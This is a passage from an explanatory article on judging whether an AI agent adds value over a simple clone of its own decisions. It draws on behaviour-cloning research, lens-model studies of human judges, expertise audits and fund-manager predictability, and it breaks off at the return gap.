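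To test this, they trained pairs of clones on the same demonstrations of five control tasks and video games. One clone in each pair could also see the previous action, which in the video game Pong appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the clones predicted the actions in held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. But the clones that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as their partners, or never did. In Pong, the clone that saw the symbol predicted the held-out actions better but played worse.

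An earlier study of simulated driving found the same pattern. A clone with access to the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without, but it drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though collision counts varied widely. Testing a clone on held-out rows of the log therefore can't rule out this problem, because the history in those rows also comes from the expert.

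Wen and colleagues traced many such failures to copying. They give the example of a driver waiting at a red light. A clone that always repeats the last action is right at every moment except when the light turns green, and then it never moves. To detect copying in their simulated robots, they measured how well a small network could predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the clones' actions were easier to predict than the original policies', and some HalfCheetah clones never started to run.

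Their correction penalized the clone for keeping information about its previous action that didn't help predict the next one. On a hopping robot, the uncorrected clone had less than a tenth of the prediction error of a corrected clone (0.00089 compared with 0.0095) but earned less than half the reward (293 compared with 683). Choosing the clone with the lower prediction error would have meant choosing the worse performer. Seeing the previous positions was still useful overall, raising the uncorrected clones' average reward in five of the six tasks.

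### Whether newer clones still copy

In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared how well a clone's previous action predicts its next one with how well the expert's does. Older clones, which predict a single best action, still copied their previous actions too much. Diffusion policies, which generate a sequence of movements by refining random noise, depended on their past actions much less than the expert did.

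Predicting several actions at once seems to help. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that robot clones with access to history no longer failed completely if they predicted long sequences of actions, but still did much worse than clones that were told the true state of the task. In one task, a robot had to enter a seven-digit password and remember how many buttons it had pressed. Training the clone to track that number made it more accurate on held-out demonstrations, but in its own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and its success rate from 56% to 19%. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations, which covered too few of the histories that a clone produces when it makes mistakes.

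Evidence is mixed on whether more data solves the problem. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 robot policies and found that long histories did less harm with more demonstrations and a better network design. When policies with long histories failed, the cause was mostly poor handling of objects, not forgetting. But Park and Levine found that history could hurt even with an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations. They give two possible explanations, one being copying and the other that a clone with more inputs has more ways to encounter something unfamiliar.

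Removing the previous action from the inputs is not always enough. *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of fast drones, reports that when the clone was not given the last speed command, it relied on the measured speed instead. The investment agent's clone could do the same, because today's holdings reveal yesterday's decision. Wen and colleagues later developed an alternative that gives extra weight in training to the moments when the action changes, and *Aero-VPA* also tried it. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, still call the general problem a hazard, and note that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another.

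Nearly all this evidence comes from robots and vehicles, which act many times a second and so repeat themselves constantly. An LLM agent that chooses among tools may give its clone less opportunity to copy the previous action. But *DeLoop* (2026) describes repeated actions as a known failure of LLM agents, so a clone that repeats itself may be imitating the agent faithfully. The evaluator can use Torne and colleagues' comparison to measure repetition in the clone's own runs and in the agent's, and suspect copying only if the clone repeats itself more.

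### Clones as complex as the agent

Making the clone larger and larger to correct these faults creates another problem. If the clone chooses each action with the same probability as the agent in every situation, their expected results are identical and the value added is zero, however skilled the agent is. Value added is therefore meaningful only relative to a limit on the clone's complexity.

Description length is one way to set the limit. It counts the bits needed to write down the clone *C*, plus the bits needed to record the agent's choices for someone who already has the clone:

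$$\text{total length} = L(C) + \sum_i \log_2\frac{1}{\pi_C(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

The less probability the clone gave to a choice, the more bits that choice takes to record. Suppose a small decision tree takes 300 bits to write down. On each of 10,000 requests with two options, it gives one option a 90% probability, and the agent picks that option 90% of the time. Recording the choices takes about 4,690 bits, for a total of 4,990. A large tree takes 3,000 bits to write down and predicts with 92% accuracy, with probabilities to match. Its total is about 7,020 bits, so the extra two points of accuracy don't justify its size.

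With 100,000 requests, the totals are about 47,200 bits for the small tree and 43,200 for the large one, so the large tree is preferred. Description length guards against memorization, but it allows bigger clones as the log grows. A fixed budget works better for comparing this year's value added with last year's.

The budget can limit the clone's size in bytes or its computing time per decision. Kohler and colleagues measured both and found that larger policies aren't always slower. A decision tree may use a lot of memory but still decide quickly, because each decision follows only one path through it. They had to rewrite every policy as a plain step-by-step program before measuring it, because optimized software made policies of very different sizes look almost the same. Small neural networks tended to do best on simple control tasks and trees on Atari games, so there is reason to try several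 types of policy within one budget.

A pretrained language model makes the accounting harder because much of its ability comes from outside the log. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) trained a small language model to imitate a program's successful games of Diplomacy, a strategy board game. With the same 1,000 games, the imitation did better when it started from a model that had already learned to predict events in the game, and better still when that model was stronger. A size limit should therefore count the whole model, not just the part that training changed.

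A strict limit can also make the clone too crude. Park and Levine's clones kept improving as they grew to about 500 million parameters, even on basic tasks where they received the exact positions of objects instead of images.

### Splitting the log and varying the clone's size

Splitting the log by time, as when choosing the lookback window, prevents several of these errors. All the steps of a task must stay in the same part of the split, because neighboring steps share most of their history. Another test is to hold out whole categories of tasks, such as all requests about furniture. If the agent barely beats its clone on later requests of familiar kinds but beats it by a wide margin on furniture requests, the agent's routine has probably stopped working for furniture, but its deliberation still helps.

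The engineer should also remove near-duplicates, such as a request that a customer submitted twice or a second attempt at the same task, because a clone can score well on them by remembering the agent's earlier answer. The engineer should keep similar requests from different customers. These are common, and the test should measure whether a simple policy can handle them.

Finally, the evaluator should show how value added changes with the size of the clone. These invented figures are for decision trees fitted to a refund agent, where a leaf is an endpoint of the tree that holds one decision:

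| Leaves in the tree | Agreement on the fitted log | Agreement on new requests | Agent's lead per 1,000 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 90 |
| 8 | 88% | 88% | 35 |
| 64 | 93% | 91% | 12 |
| 512 | 97% | 90% | 18 |
| 4,096 | 100% | 85% | 50 |

As the trees grow, the agent's lead over them falls, then rises once they start to memorize their training data. An evaluator who tested only the smallest or the largest tree would greatly overstate the agent's value. If the 64-leaf tree agreed with the agent most often on the separate selection set, the main result is a lead of 12. If the lead were still falling at the largest size the budget allowed, the evaluator could say only that the agent beats clones of that size and that a somewhat larger one might match it.

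## Separating pattern, noise and informative departures

A clone can disagree with its agent for different reasons. In the refund example, the two differed on 100 of 1,000 requests. On some of these, the agent may have noticed something the clone couldn't see, such as a suspicious phrase in the customer's message. On others, it may have made a choice that it would reverse if it saw the same request again. The first kind of disagreement adds value, but a count of disagreements doesn't separate it from the second.

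An agent's decisions therefore divide into three parts. The pattern is whatever the clone reproduces. Noise is random variation between runs on the same input. The third part consists of departures from the clone that the agent would repeat. These are informative if they help predict the correct decision, but they can also be quirks, such as referring every request written in capital letters.

### The noise floor

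Rerunning the agent on the same requests measures its noise. Suppose the refund agent decides each request twice, and its two decisions differ on 6% of requests. Even a policy that perfectly predicts the agent's usual choice on each request will still disagree with it on 3% to 6% of them, and this disagreement is the noise floor.

To see where the range comes from, let *q* be the probability that the agent makes its less usual choice on a given request. Two runs differ when exactly one of them is unusual. The clone always makes the usual choice, so it differs from the agent whenever the agent's single run is unusual:

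$$P(\text{two runs differ}) = 2q(1-q), \qquad P(\text{agent and clone differ}) = q$$

If *q* is the same for every request, 2*q*(1 − *q*) = 0.06 gives *q* = 0.031, and the clone disagrees with the agent on 3.1% of requests. At the other extreme, the agent always makes the same choice on 88% of requests and chooses as if by coin toss on the other 12%. Two runs then differ on half of that 12%, or 6% of all requests, and the clone also disagrees with the agent on 6%. Every other mixture gives a disagreement rate between the clone and the agent of 3.1% to 6%.

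More reruns narrow the range. With ten runs per request, the first kind of agent makes an unusual choice at least once on about 27% of requests, usually in only one of the ten runs. The second kind splits its choices roughly evenly on 12% of requests and makes the same choice every time on the rest.

For the 1,000 refund requests, the noise floor is 31 to 60 disagreements. The actual clone has 100, which is 40 to 69 more than a perfect clone would have. Improving the clone can't be expected to raise its agreement rate above 94% to 97%.

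The evaluator can also find out which disagreements are noise by rerunning the agent on just those 100 requests, say nine times each. The original run should not count toward the agent's usual choice, because the evaluator selected it for disagreeing with the clone. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Agent's usual choice in nine reruns | Requests | Agent originally right | Clone right |
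|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the clone's | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Different from the clone's | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The agent's lead of 20 correct decisions combines a gain of 35 from its repeatable departures with a loss of 15 from its slips. If it had made its usual choice on those 45 requests, it would have been right on 885 requests instead of 870. But the extra 15 correct decisions are worth only $75, and the 900 reruns cost $270, so the shop would not want to repeat the reruns every month.

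Each rerun must start from exactly the same information the agent had the first time. An agent that always picks its most probable output may repeat itself exactly, which puts its measured noise floor near zero. Its choices can still depend on trivial details, so the evaluator should also vary the order of the fields or the wording of the prompt and count any reversals as noise.

### The lens model equation

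Psychologists divide numerical judgments in a similar way, based on Brunswik's lens model. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, describe a typical case in which physicians looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and judged how severe each case was. The features of a slide are the cues, and the number of months the patient survived is the outcome.

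The researcher fits two linear formulas to the same cues. One predicts the outcomes and the other predicts the physician's judgments. The formula for the judgments is a clone of the physician, since it makes no use of outcomes. The lens model equation then breaks down the judge's accuracy *r*:

$$r = R_s\,(G\,R_e) + C\,\sqrt{(1-R_s^2)(1-R_e^2)}$$

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| *r* | Correlation between the judge's judgments and the outcomes |
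| *R*ₑ | Correlation between the outcomes and the formula that predicts them |
| *R*ₛ | Correlation between the judgments and the formula that predicts them |
| *G* | Correlation between the predictions of the two formulas |
| *C* | Correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained |

The equation follows from how regression works. Scale the outcomes and the judgments so that each has a variance of 1. Each then splits into a part predicted by its formula and a remainder, with standard deviations *R* and √(1 − *R*²). In a linear regression, the remainder is uncorrelated with every cue, so the predicted part of the judgments cannot correlate with the remainder of the outcomes, or the other way round. Only two products are left, one for the predicted parts and one for the remainders. (For clones that are not linear, such as decision trees, the cross terms may not vanish.)

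The clone applies the judge's formula without ever departing from it. Its own accuracy is therefore *G*·*R*ₑ, which is what the equation gives when *R*ₛ is 1. The judge does better than the clone only if the second term makes up for what the judge loses by being less consistent:

$$C\,\sqrt{(1-R_s^2)(1-R_e^2)} \;>\; (1-R_s)\,G\,R_e$$

Suppose *G* is 0.9, *R*ₑ is 0.7 and *R*ₛ is 0.8. The clone's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The first term of the judge's accuracy is 0.63 × 0.8 = 0.504, so the second term must exceed 0.126 for the judge to beat the clone. The square root that multiplies *C* is about 0.43, so *C* must exceed 0.126 / 0.43, or about 0.29. The judge's accuracy would be 0.53 if *C* were 0.05, which is clearly below the clone's, and 0.68 if *C* were 0.4, which is above it.

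*C* measures informative departures. It is positive if the judge tends to go higher than the formula in cases where the outcome is also higher than expected from the cues. This can happen because the judge has information outside the cues, or combines the cues in a useful way that a linear formula can't represent.

Kaufmann and colleagues call *R*ₛ consistency, but a judge who always gives the same answer in the same case will still have an *R*ₛ below 1 if the judge's rule has exceptions. Reruns can separate these exceptions from noise. In the example, the formula explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the judgments. If the judge's repeated judgments of the same cases correlate at 0.70, then 70% of the variance is repeatable. The variance is therefore 64% linear pattern, 6% repeatable departures and 30% noise.

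This makes it harder for the judge to outperform the simple policy. Noise can't predict outcomes, so the highest possible *C* is √(0.06 / 0.36), or about 0.41. For *C* to reach the required 0.29, the small repeatable part would need a correlation of 0.72 with the part of the outcome that the cues don't predict.

### Models of human judges

Psychologists have compared people with models of themselves since the 1960s. They call the practice bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical method of the same name. Goldberg's classic argument for it is that clinicians get tired, bored and distracted, so they judge the same case differently on different days. This random error can only lower their accuracy, and a formula fitted to their judgments leaves it out. Goldberg added that, for many kinds of clinical decisions, a linear formula predicts judges about as well as their own repeat judgments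 do, which would mean that almost all of the difference between their judgments and the formula's predictions is noise.

In Goldberg's data, 29 clinical psychologists judged whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. The typical clinician had a *G* of 0.68, an *R*ₑ of 0.46, an *R*ₛ of 0.77 and a *C* of 0.08. The clinician's accuracy was 0.28 and the model's was 0.31. The clinician would have needed a *C* of about 0.13 to beat the model.

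The advantage is small, but it held up on new cases. When Goldberg fitted the models to a seventh of the patients and tested them on the others, 79% of the models beat their clinicians. With only a tenth of the patients for fitting, 72% did. The one clear exception among the seven groups of patients was a group of 181, in which the typical clinician scored 0.20 and the typical model 0.13.

Averaging all 29 clinicians' judgments removed the models' advantage. The average judgment had an accuracy of 0.35, compared with 0.33 for a model fitted to it. The average judgment also had an *R*ₛ of 0.89 and a *C* of 0.13, both higher than the typical clinician's. Averaging removed much of the noise, which left a larger share of useful information in the residual. Averaging several reruns of an AI agent should have a similar effect, although reruns share the agent's mistakes in a way that 29 different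 people do not.

Dawes (1971) found that bootstrapping also worked for graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews that study with four others. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's later opinions of the students, and a model of the committee reached 0.25. This is weak evidence by itself, because changes in the rating scale left only 23 students for measuring the committee's accuracy.

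Dawes also asked whether the models won because they had captured the judges' expertise. With a colleague, Corrigan, Dawes built 10,000 formulas for each task with random weights. The only thing these formulas got right by design was the direction of each cue, such as higher test scores counting in an applicant's favor. Another formula gave every cue the same weight. The table shows the correlation of each with the outcomes:

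| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

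Random weights did about as well on average as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better every time. The judges' weights therefore added little beyond the choice of cues and their directions. In the last task, the experimenters had calculated the correct values by multiplying pairs of cues, yet linear models still beat the people who had learned the task. An evaluator can likewise compare an AI agent's clone with a formula that uses equal weights. If the formula does as well as the clone, the agent's skill on these cases lies mostly in choosing the cues and their directions.

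The one published exception that Dawes knew of involved 43 bank loan officers, who judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. Libby (1976) found that the officers classified an average of 44.4 firms correctly and their models 43.3, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. But some of the financial ratios in the data had extremely uneven distributions. After Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat their officers. The officers' judgments had not changed, so their apparent insight came from badly fitted models. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 48 firms correctly, more than the average officer or model.

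### Results across many studies

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. On average, the judges' decisions had a correlation of 0.55 with the outcomes, and the predictions of models of the judges had a correlation of 0.64. When a task has two options and both the judge's decisions and the outcomes are split evenly between them, a correlation of *r* means that (1 + *r*)/2 of the decisions are correct, so these averages would correspond to about 78% and 82% correct.

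These figures somewhat overstate the models' performance, because many of the studies fitted and scored the models on the same cases. Karelaia and Hogarth themselves write that a proper test needs new cases.

The models' lead was larger when the outcomes were more predictable, the judges were less consistent and *C* was smaller. This follows from the lens model equation and agrees with an earlier review by Camerer (1981). An AI agent should therefore have the best chance of beating a simple clone if it is very consistent, or if the clone's inputs leave out a lot that matters.

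Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which judges received feedback or had a chance to learn, since people seldom get such feedback at work. That left 35 studies, with 52 tasks and 1,110 models. The models led the judges by an average of 0.07, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.13. Kaufmann and Wittmann count 42 tasks in favor of the models, but this appears to include six in which the difference rounds to zero.

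The exceptions varied widely. Clinicians who estimated patients' IQs from inkblot tests outperformed their models by 0.14 and 0.17, and students on the same task outperformed theirs by 0.19. Managers who predicted the success of life insurance salesmen outperformed their models by 0.08. Four weather forecasters tied with their models on all four tasks. At the other extreme, models of eight students who guessed other people's attitudes outperformed the students by about 0.7, a far larger margin than in any other study.

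It is unclear whether experts do better against their models than novices do. In the main analysis, the models outperformed experts by only 0.03 and novices by 0.12. But when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a smaller set of studies for measurement error and similar problems, the models outperformed experts by 0.22 and novices by 0.17.

### When the expert knows more than the model

Most of these studies gave the judges and the models the same page of numbers. Dawes's conclusion that models predict better applies when both use the same recorded information. A critic can object that this removes the expert's main advantage, since a physician can normally talk to the patient and a bank officer can visit the firm. An experiment that withholds such information may mostly measure how well people do mental arithmetic.

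Karelaia and Hogarth's data allow a partial reply, because in some studies the judges had to find the cues for themselves and in some they worked in a natural setting:

| Tasks | Judges' accuracy | *C* | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers supplied the cues | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Judges had to find the cues | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Laboratory | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Field | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
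| Novices | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Experts | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The models were still ahead on average in every row, so missing information cannot explain the whole result. But the critic is partly right, because *C* was four times as large and the models' lead was half as large when judges found their own cues. The lead almost disappeared against experts.

Dawes instead replies that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In the Hodgkin's disease study, the physicians' overall severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. But a regression on the features that the same physicians had recorded from the slides did predict survival. Dawes also complains that critics keep proposing better judges or more important outcomes without producing a study in which these make a difference.

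This suggests another way to divide the work, in which the AI agent records the relevant facts from each customer's message, such as whether the customer mentions damage, and a simple policy decides. If this does as well as letting the agent decide, the agent's value is in reading the messages. The saving may be modest, though, because the agent still has to read every message.

### Language models with the wrong weights

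A clone improves on a judge only if the judge's policy is basically sound. If *G* is negative, the judge weights the cues in the wrong direction, and applying those weights more consistently makes the results worse.

*Represented but misread* (2026) found several language models in this position when it applied the lens model equation to their judgments about who had written short chat messages. A linear formula predicted authorship with an *R*ₑ of 0.40 on held-out messages. But *G* was −0.61 for Qwen3 and −0.58 for Gemma 3 12B, both after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. A linear clone of Qwen3 would therefore have an accuracy of about −0.61 × 0.40 = −0.24, which is worse than guessing. Qwen3's inconsistency would bring its own accuracy closer to zero, so it would probably beat its clone without having any useful insight.

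The same study found that language models weighted cues wrongly when judging whether reviews were truthful. After post-training, all the models rated long, detailed reviews as more truthful, although length and detail had almost no correlation (0.03) with the truth. They ignored first-person pronouns, the most useful single cue, which had a correlation of −0.33.

A policy fitted to a language model's choices can also reveal shortcuts. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) had language models compare two things on a numerical attribute, and separately collected the number each model gave for each thing. A formula based on three superficial cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than their own numbers did. For larger models, the numbers were the better predictor, though the formula remained competitive.

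The clone's weights are useful even without data on outcomes. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses the lens model to compare how organizations and language models weight the same cues. A shop could use the same method to check whether its agent gives a customer's past refunds as much weight as its staff do.

### Testing whether departures predict outcomes

An agent can have valuable information and still perform worse than its clone because its choices are noisy. Comparing their results can't reveal this, so the evaluator needs to test separately whether the agent's choices still predict the outcome among cases the clone doesn't distinguish. Economists run a similar test when they examine the returns on trades that a model failed to predict.

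Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed such a test for human experts. Let *X* be the recorded information about a case, *Y* the outcome and *Ŷ* the expert's decision. If the expert has no useful information beyond *X*, then the decision and the outcome are independent once *X* is known:

$$H_0:\; Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

The test, called ExpertTest, first pairs cases that are as similar as possible in *X* and counts the expert's errors. It then swaps the two decisions in each pair with probability one half and counts the errors in the shuffled set. It repeats the shuffling many times, for example 1,000. If the expert has no extra information, the real decisions should do no better than the shuffled ones. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled sets with fewer errors than the real set.

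Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard risk score uses nine facts about the patient, such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor had to return to the hospital in that time.

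The score arguably did better than the physicians. The physicians admitted 86% of patients and were right 55% of the time. The rule "admit anyone with a score above 1" was right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the physicians' 99%. A hospital might conclude from these figures alone that the physicians added nothing.

ExpertTest led to a different conclusion. Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Swapping the physicians' decisions within a pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. The other 956 pairs were uninformative because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. The p-value was below 0.001, so the physicians must have used information beyond the nine facts. They may have considered whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe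 bleeding more likely and are not part of the score.

This is strong evidence that the physicians had extra information, but not that they had much, since it showed up in only 44 of 1,000 pairs. The test also needs many pairs. With only the 100 closest pairs, the split was 5 to 1 and the p-value was 0.061.

### Applying the test to an agent

For the refund agent, the evaluator would pair requests that have the same values in every column the clone uses. Suppose there are 400 such pairs, and in 40 of them the agent approved one request and referred the other, and the auditor found that one deserved approval and the other referral. If the agent's decisions matched the auditor's in 29 of these 40 pairs and reversed them in 11, the agent probably saw something useful that isn't in the columns. Choosing at random which request to approve would match the auditor in at least 29 pairs only about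 0.3% of the time. A split of 21 to 19 would suggest that the agent's departures from the clone on these requests were mostly noise.

Pairs that are similar but not identical can give a false alarm. If the agent approves refunds up to $200 and refers larger ones, it will treat requests for $195 and $205 differently. The test result could then wrongly suggest that the agent used hidden information, although the log includes the amount.

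When the clone has many inputs, few requests will match exactly on all of them. The evaluator can instead match requests to which the clone gives the same probability of approval. This test also detects an agent that uses the inputs better than the clone does. If the agent passes it but not the exact-match test, the engineer should try a better clone before crediting the agent with extra information.

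Both versions assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the outcome, a limitation that Alur and colleagues acknowledge for physicians. The assumption holds for refund requests, because whether a request deserves approval doesn't depend on what the agent decides. But if an agent chooses which customers to call and the outcome is whether they stay, the calls may persuade some of them to stay. The agent's choices would then predict the outcome even if it had picked the customers at random.

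### Information without better decisions

An agent's departures can be informative without making its decisions better. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, extended the test to groups of cases that a whole class of algorithms cannot tell apart. In such a group *S*, no algorithm *f* in the class has more than a negligible covariance with the outcome:

$$|\,\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)\,| \le \alpha$$

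They applied this to 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to detect a fully or partly collapsed lung. The radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well overall. But all eight algorithms reported a collapse for 148 of the X-rays, so they could not distinguish between these patients. The radiologists could to some extent, and one of them correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients without a collapse and identified 84.0% of those with one.

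The radiologists had only the X-rays, so they were reading the same images differently, whereas the emergency physicians could learn things from the patient. But the correct answers came from the majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of the apparent skill could be a shared habit of the profession.

The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapse and 42 did not, so the algorithms were right about 106 patients. The radiologist correctly cleared 18 patients but missed 17 collapses, and was right about 107. By the same calculation, the other two radiologists were right about 107 and 97. All three gave useful information, but following any one of them instead of the algorithms would have gained at most one correct diagnosis.

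Before the radiologist's opinion, a patient in this group had a 72% chance of a collapse. If the radiologist saw one, the chance rose to 79%, and if not, it fell to 49%. That drop could still be a good reason to order another scan, even though it is a poor reason to send the patient home. A shop could use its agent similarly, running the clone on every request and calling the agent only in groups where the agent's choices have predicted outcomes before. When the two differ, a member of staff could review the request. The shop would have to choose those groups using past requests and check the benefit on new ones.

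## Whether hard-to-predict decisions turn out better

If an agent's departures from its clone reflect good judgment, the decisions the clone fails to predict should turn out better than the ones it predicts. This is convenient to test in investing, because filings and trading logs record the decisions and market prices later show how they turned out. The largest study of human fund managers found that those who were hard to predict performed slightly better. Nobody has yet run the same test on AI traders, which have so far shown little skill of any kind.

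### A clone for fund managers

Cohen and colleagues studied 1,706 actively managed US stock funds between 1990 and 2023. For every stock in a fund, they compared the number of shares held at the end of each quarter with the number held at the end of the next. They counted a rise of at least 1% as a buy, a fall of at least 1% as a sell, and any smaller change as a hold.

They trained a recurrent neural network to predict these choices. Its inputs included the fund's size and past returns, money flowing in and out of the fund, the stock's valuation and recent performance, interest rates, the trades of similar funds, and the number of shares the fund had held in earlier quarters. They trained the network on 20 quarters and tested it on the next 8, then moved both periods forward one quarter at a time. They trained it to match the manager's choices, whether or not those choices made money, so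 it counts as a clone.

Always guessing the fund's most frequent choice was right 52% of the time on average, but it was wrong more often than right for 44% of managers. The network was right 71% of the time on average, and was wrong more often than right for only 11% of managers.

These figures cover only stocks that a fund had already held for eight quarters in a row, so they leave out a manager's first purchase of a stock, which may take more judgment than any later decision about it. The data may also make some managers look more predictable than they were. Some funds reported their holdings only twice a year, and Cohen and colleagues filled the quarters in between with the last known holdings. These funds therefore appear not to have traded in those quarters, and a network given past share counts could learn to predict this pattern.

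Managers who had been at a fund for a long time or ran several funds were easier to predict. Managers with more of their own money in the fund, managers facing more competitors, and larger teams were harder to predict. This fits the idea that people deliberate more when they have more at stake, but the differences are small. For example, predictability was only about 2.4 percentage points higher with ten more years of average tenure.

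### Returns of predictable and unpredictable managers

Each quarter, Cohen and colleagues sorted the managers into five equal groups by how well the network had predicted them. They then followed each group's returns, measured relative to the average fund of the same type:

| Managers | Return after one quarter | Return after four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Least predictable fifth | +0.14% | +0.36% |
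| Second fifth | +0.06% | +0.34% |
| Middle fifth | +0.06% | +0.18% |
| Fourth fifth | −0.04% | +0.06% |
| Most predictable fifth | −0.09% | −0.42% |
| Least minus most predictable | 0.23 points | 0.79 points |

The 0.79-point difference has a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 1.3. It is about equal to the sample's average management fee of 0.78% a year. More than half of it comes from the drop between the fourth and fifth groups, so the result is stronger evidence that very predictable managers do badly than that unusual managers do well.

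A second comparison looks inside each fund. Positions that the network predicted wrongly returned 7.98% a year, while those it predicted correctly returned 7.07%. (One sentence in the paper has the correctly predicted positions ahead, but this contradicts the paper's own figures.)

This comparison ignores the direction of the trade, so it isn't direct evidence that the unpredicted decisions were better. Suppose the network predicts that a manager will keep a stock, but the manager sells it and it then rises by 10%. The stock counts as a wrongly predicted position with an excellent return, although the manager would have done better to keep it. To judge the decisions, the evaluator would have to count a rise after a sale against the manager.

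A prediction about a manager's trades between March and June can't be checked until June. The paper does not say whether the 7.98% and 7.07% are returns from the quarter of the trade or the quarter after it. If they come from the same quarter, the return may be the reason the prediction was wrong. For instance, a company might announce unexpectedly good results in April, and its shares might rise so much that a manager who rarely sells takes some profit. The comparison between managers doesn't have this problem, because it uses returns from after the period in which the network was tested on those managers.

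The 0.91-point gap is also less certain than its reported t-statistic of 12.4 suggests. The calculation appears to treat every fund in every quarter as a separate observation, although many funds own the same stocks. It puts the average return of the wrongly predicted positions within about 0.25 points of 7.98%, which is implausibly precise for stock returns over three decades.

A third comparison ranks the stocks themselves by how well the network predicted the trades of all the funds that held them. In the following quarter, the least predictable fifth of stocks returned 8.71% at an annual rate and the most predictable fifth 4.47%. This is the largest effect in the study, but the ranking again treats unexpected sales the same as unexpected purchases. The effect could arise because managers behave unusually when there is important news about a company, even if they don't respond to it well.

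### Reuter's objections

Jonathan Reuter, an economist at Boston College, discussed an earlier version of the paper at a conference in December 2025. His main objection, in *Discussion of Mimicking Finance* (Reuter, 2025), is that predicting the general direction of a trade is only a first step toward predicting how much a manager will trade and when. Adding 2% to a holding and tripling it both count as a "buy", so the clone gets full credit for predicting "buy" in either case.

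This objection matters for measuring value added because a clone that predicts only "buy", "hold" or "sell" has no portfolio, and so no return to subtract from the manager's. Cohen and colleagues measured how often the clone's predictions matched the managers' decisions and how well the managers did, but not how well the clone would have done in their place. The most predictable managers trailed similar funds by 0.42%, and their clones could have done better or worse.

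Reuter also suggests other explanations for the returns. Investors who frequently move money in and out force a fund to trade, which could make its trading more predictable and lower its returns. Managers who hold unusual portfolios for their type of fund may have lasting skill. A fund that drifts into a different investing style could look unpredictable and beat the funds it is compared with because it no longer resembles them.

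The February 2026 version of the paper addresses some of this. Adjusting the returns for the stocks' size, valuation and other general characteristics left the difference between the extreme groups at 0.78 to 0.82 points, so a simple drift in style is unlikely to explain it. Cohen and colleagues also controlled for Active Share, the fraction of a fund's portfolio that differs from its benchmark index. This helps check whether predictable managers are just those who stay close to an index while charging for active management. The association between predictability and returns became slightly stronger with this control, and it stayed about the same after they also accounted for the fund's past returns.

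They did not control for investor flows in these comparisons. They found that funds with larger inflows were harder to predict, which is the opposite of what Reuter's explanation requires. But Reuter is concerned with how much flows vary, and a fund with small net inflows over the years can still be constantly buying and selling to accommodate its investors.

Some of the return on unpredictable stocks could also come from holding companies with good earnings news. Cohen and colleagues found that managers' trades were slightly harder to predict in companies whose profits had beaten forecasts. Share prices have long tended to keep rising after such news, and the standard adjustments do not account for this effect.

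Even if predictability itself affects returns, it is a weak guide to a fund's future returns. It explained about 0.5% of the variation in returns between funds. A manager who was one standard deviation (14 percentage points) less predictable could expect to earn about 0.14 points more over the following year.

The clone may also be a poor one. Cohen and colleagues report only one simple baseline, the most frequent choice, which is the same for every stock in the fund. They do not report the accuracy of a small decision tree or of a rule such as "do what the manager did with this stock last quarter". Such a rule might explain most of the improvement from 52% to 71%. Reuter, who also asked ChatGPT to criticize the paper, thought its call for comparisons with more models was reasonable. A period of 20 quarters contains only about a dozen overlapping eight-quarter sequences, which is very little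 data for training a neural network. If some funds' clones fit badly for this reason, their managers will look unpredictable even if they follow simple rules.

### The return gap

A rival measure skips prediction altogether. Kacperczyk, Sialm and Zheng (2008) compared what a fund earned with what it would have earned if the manager had left its last reported holdings alone. They called the difference the return gap:

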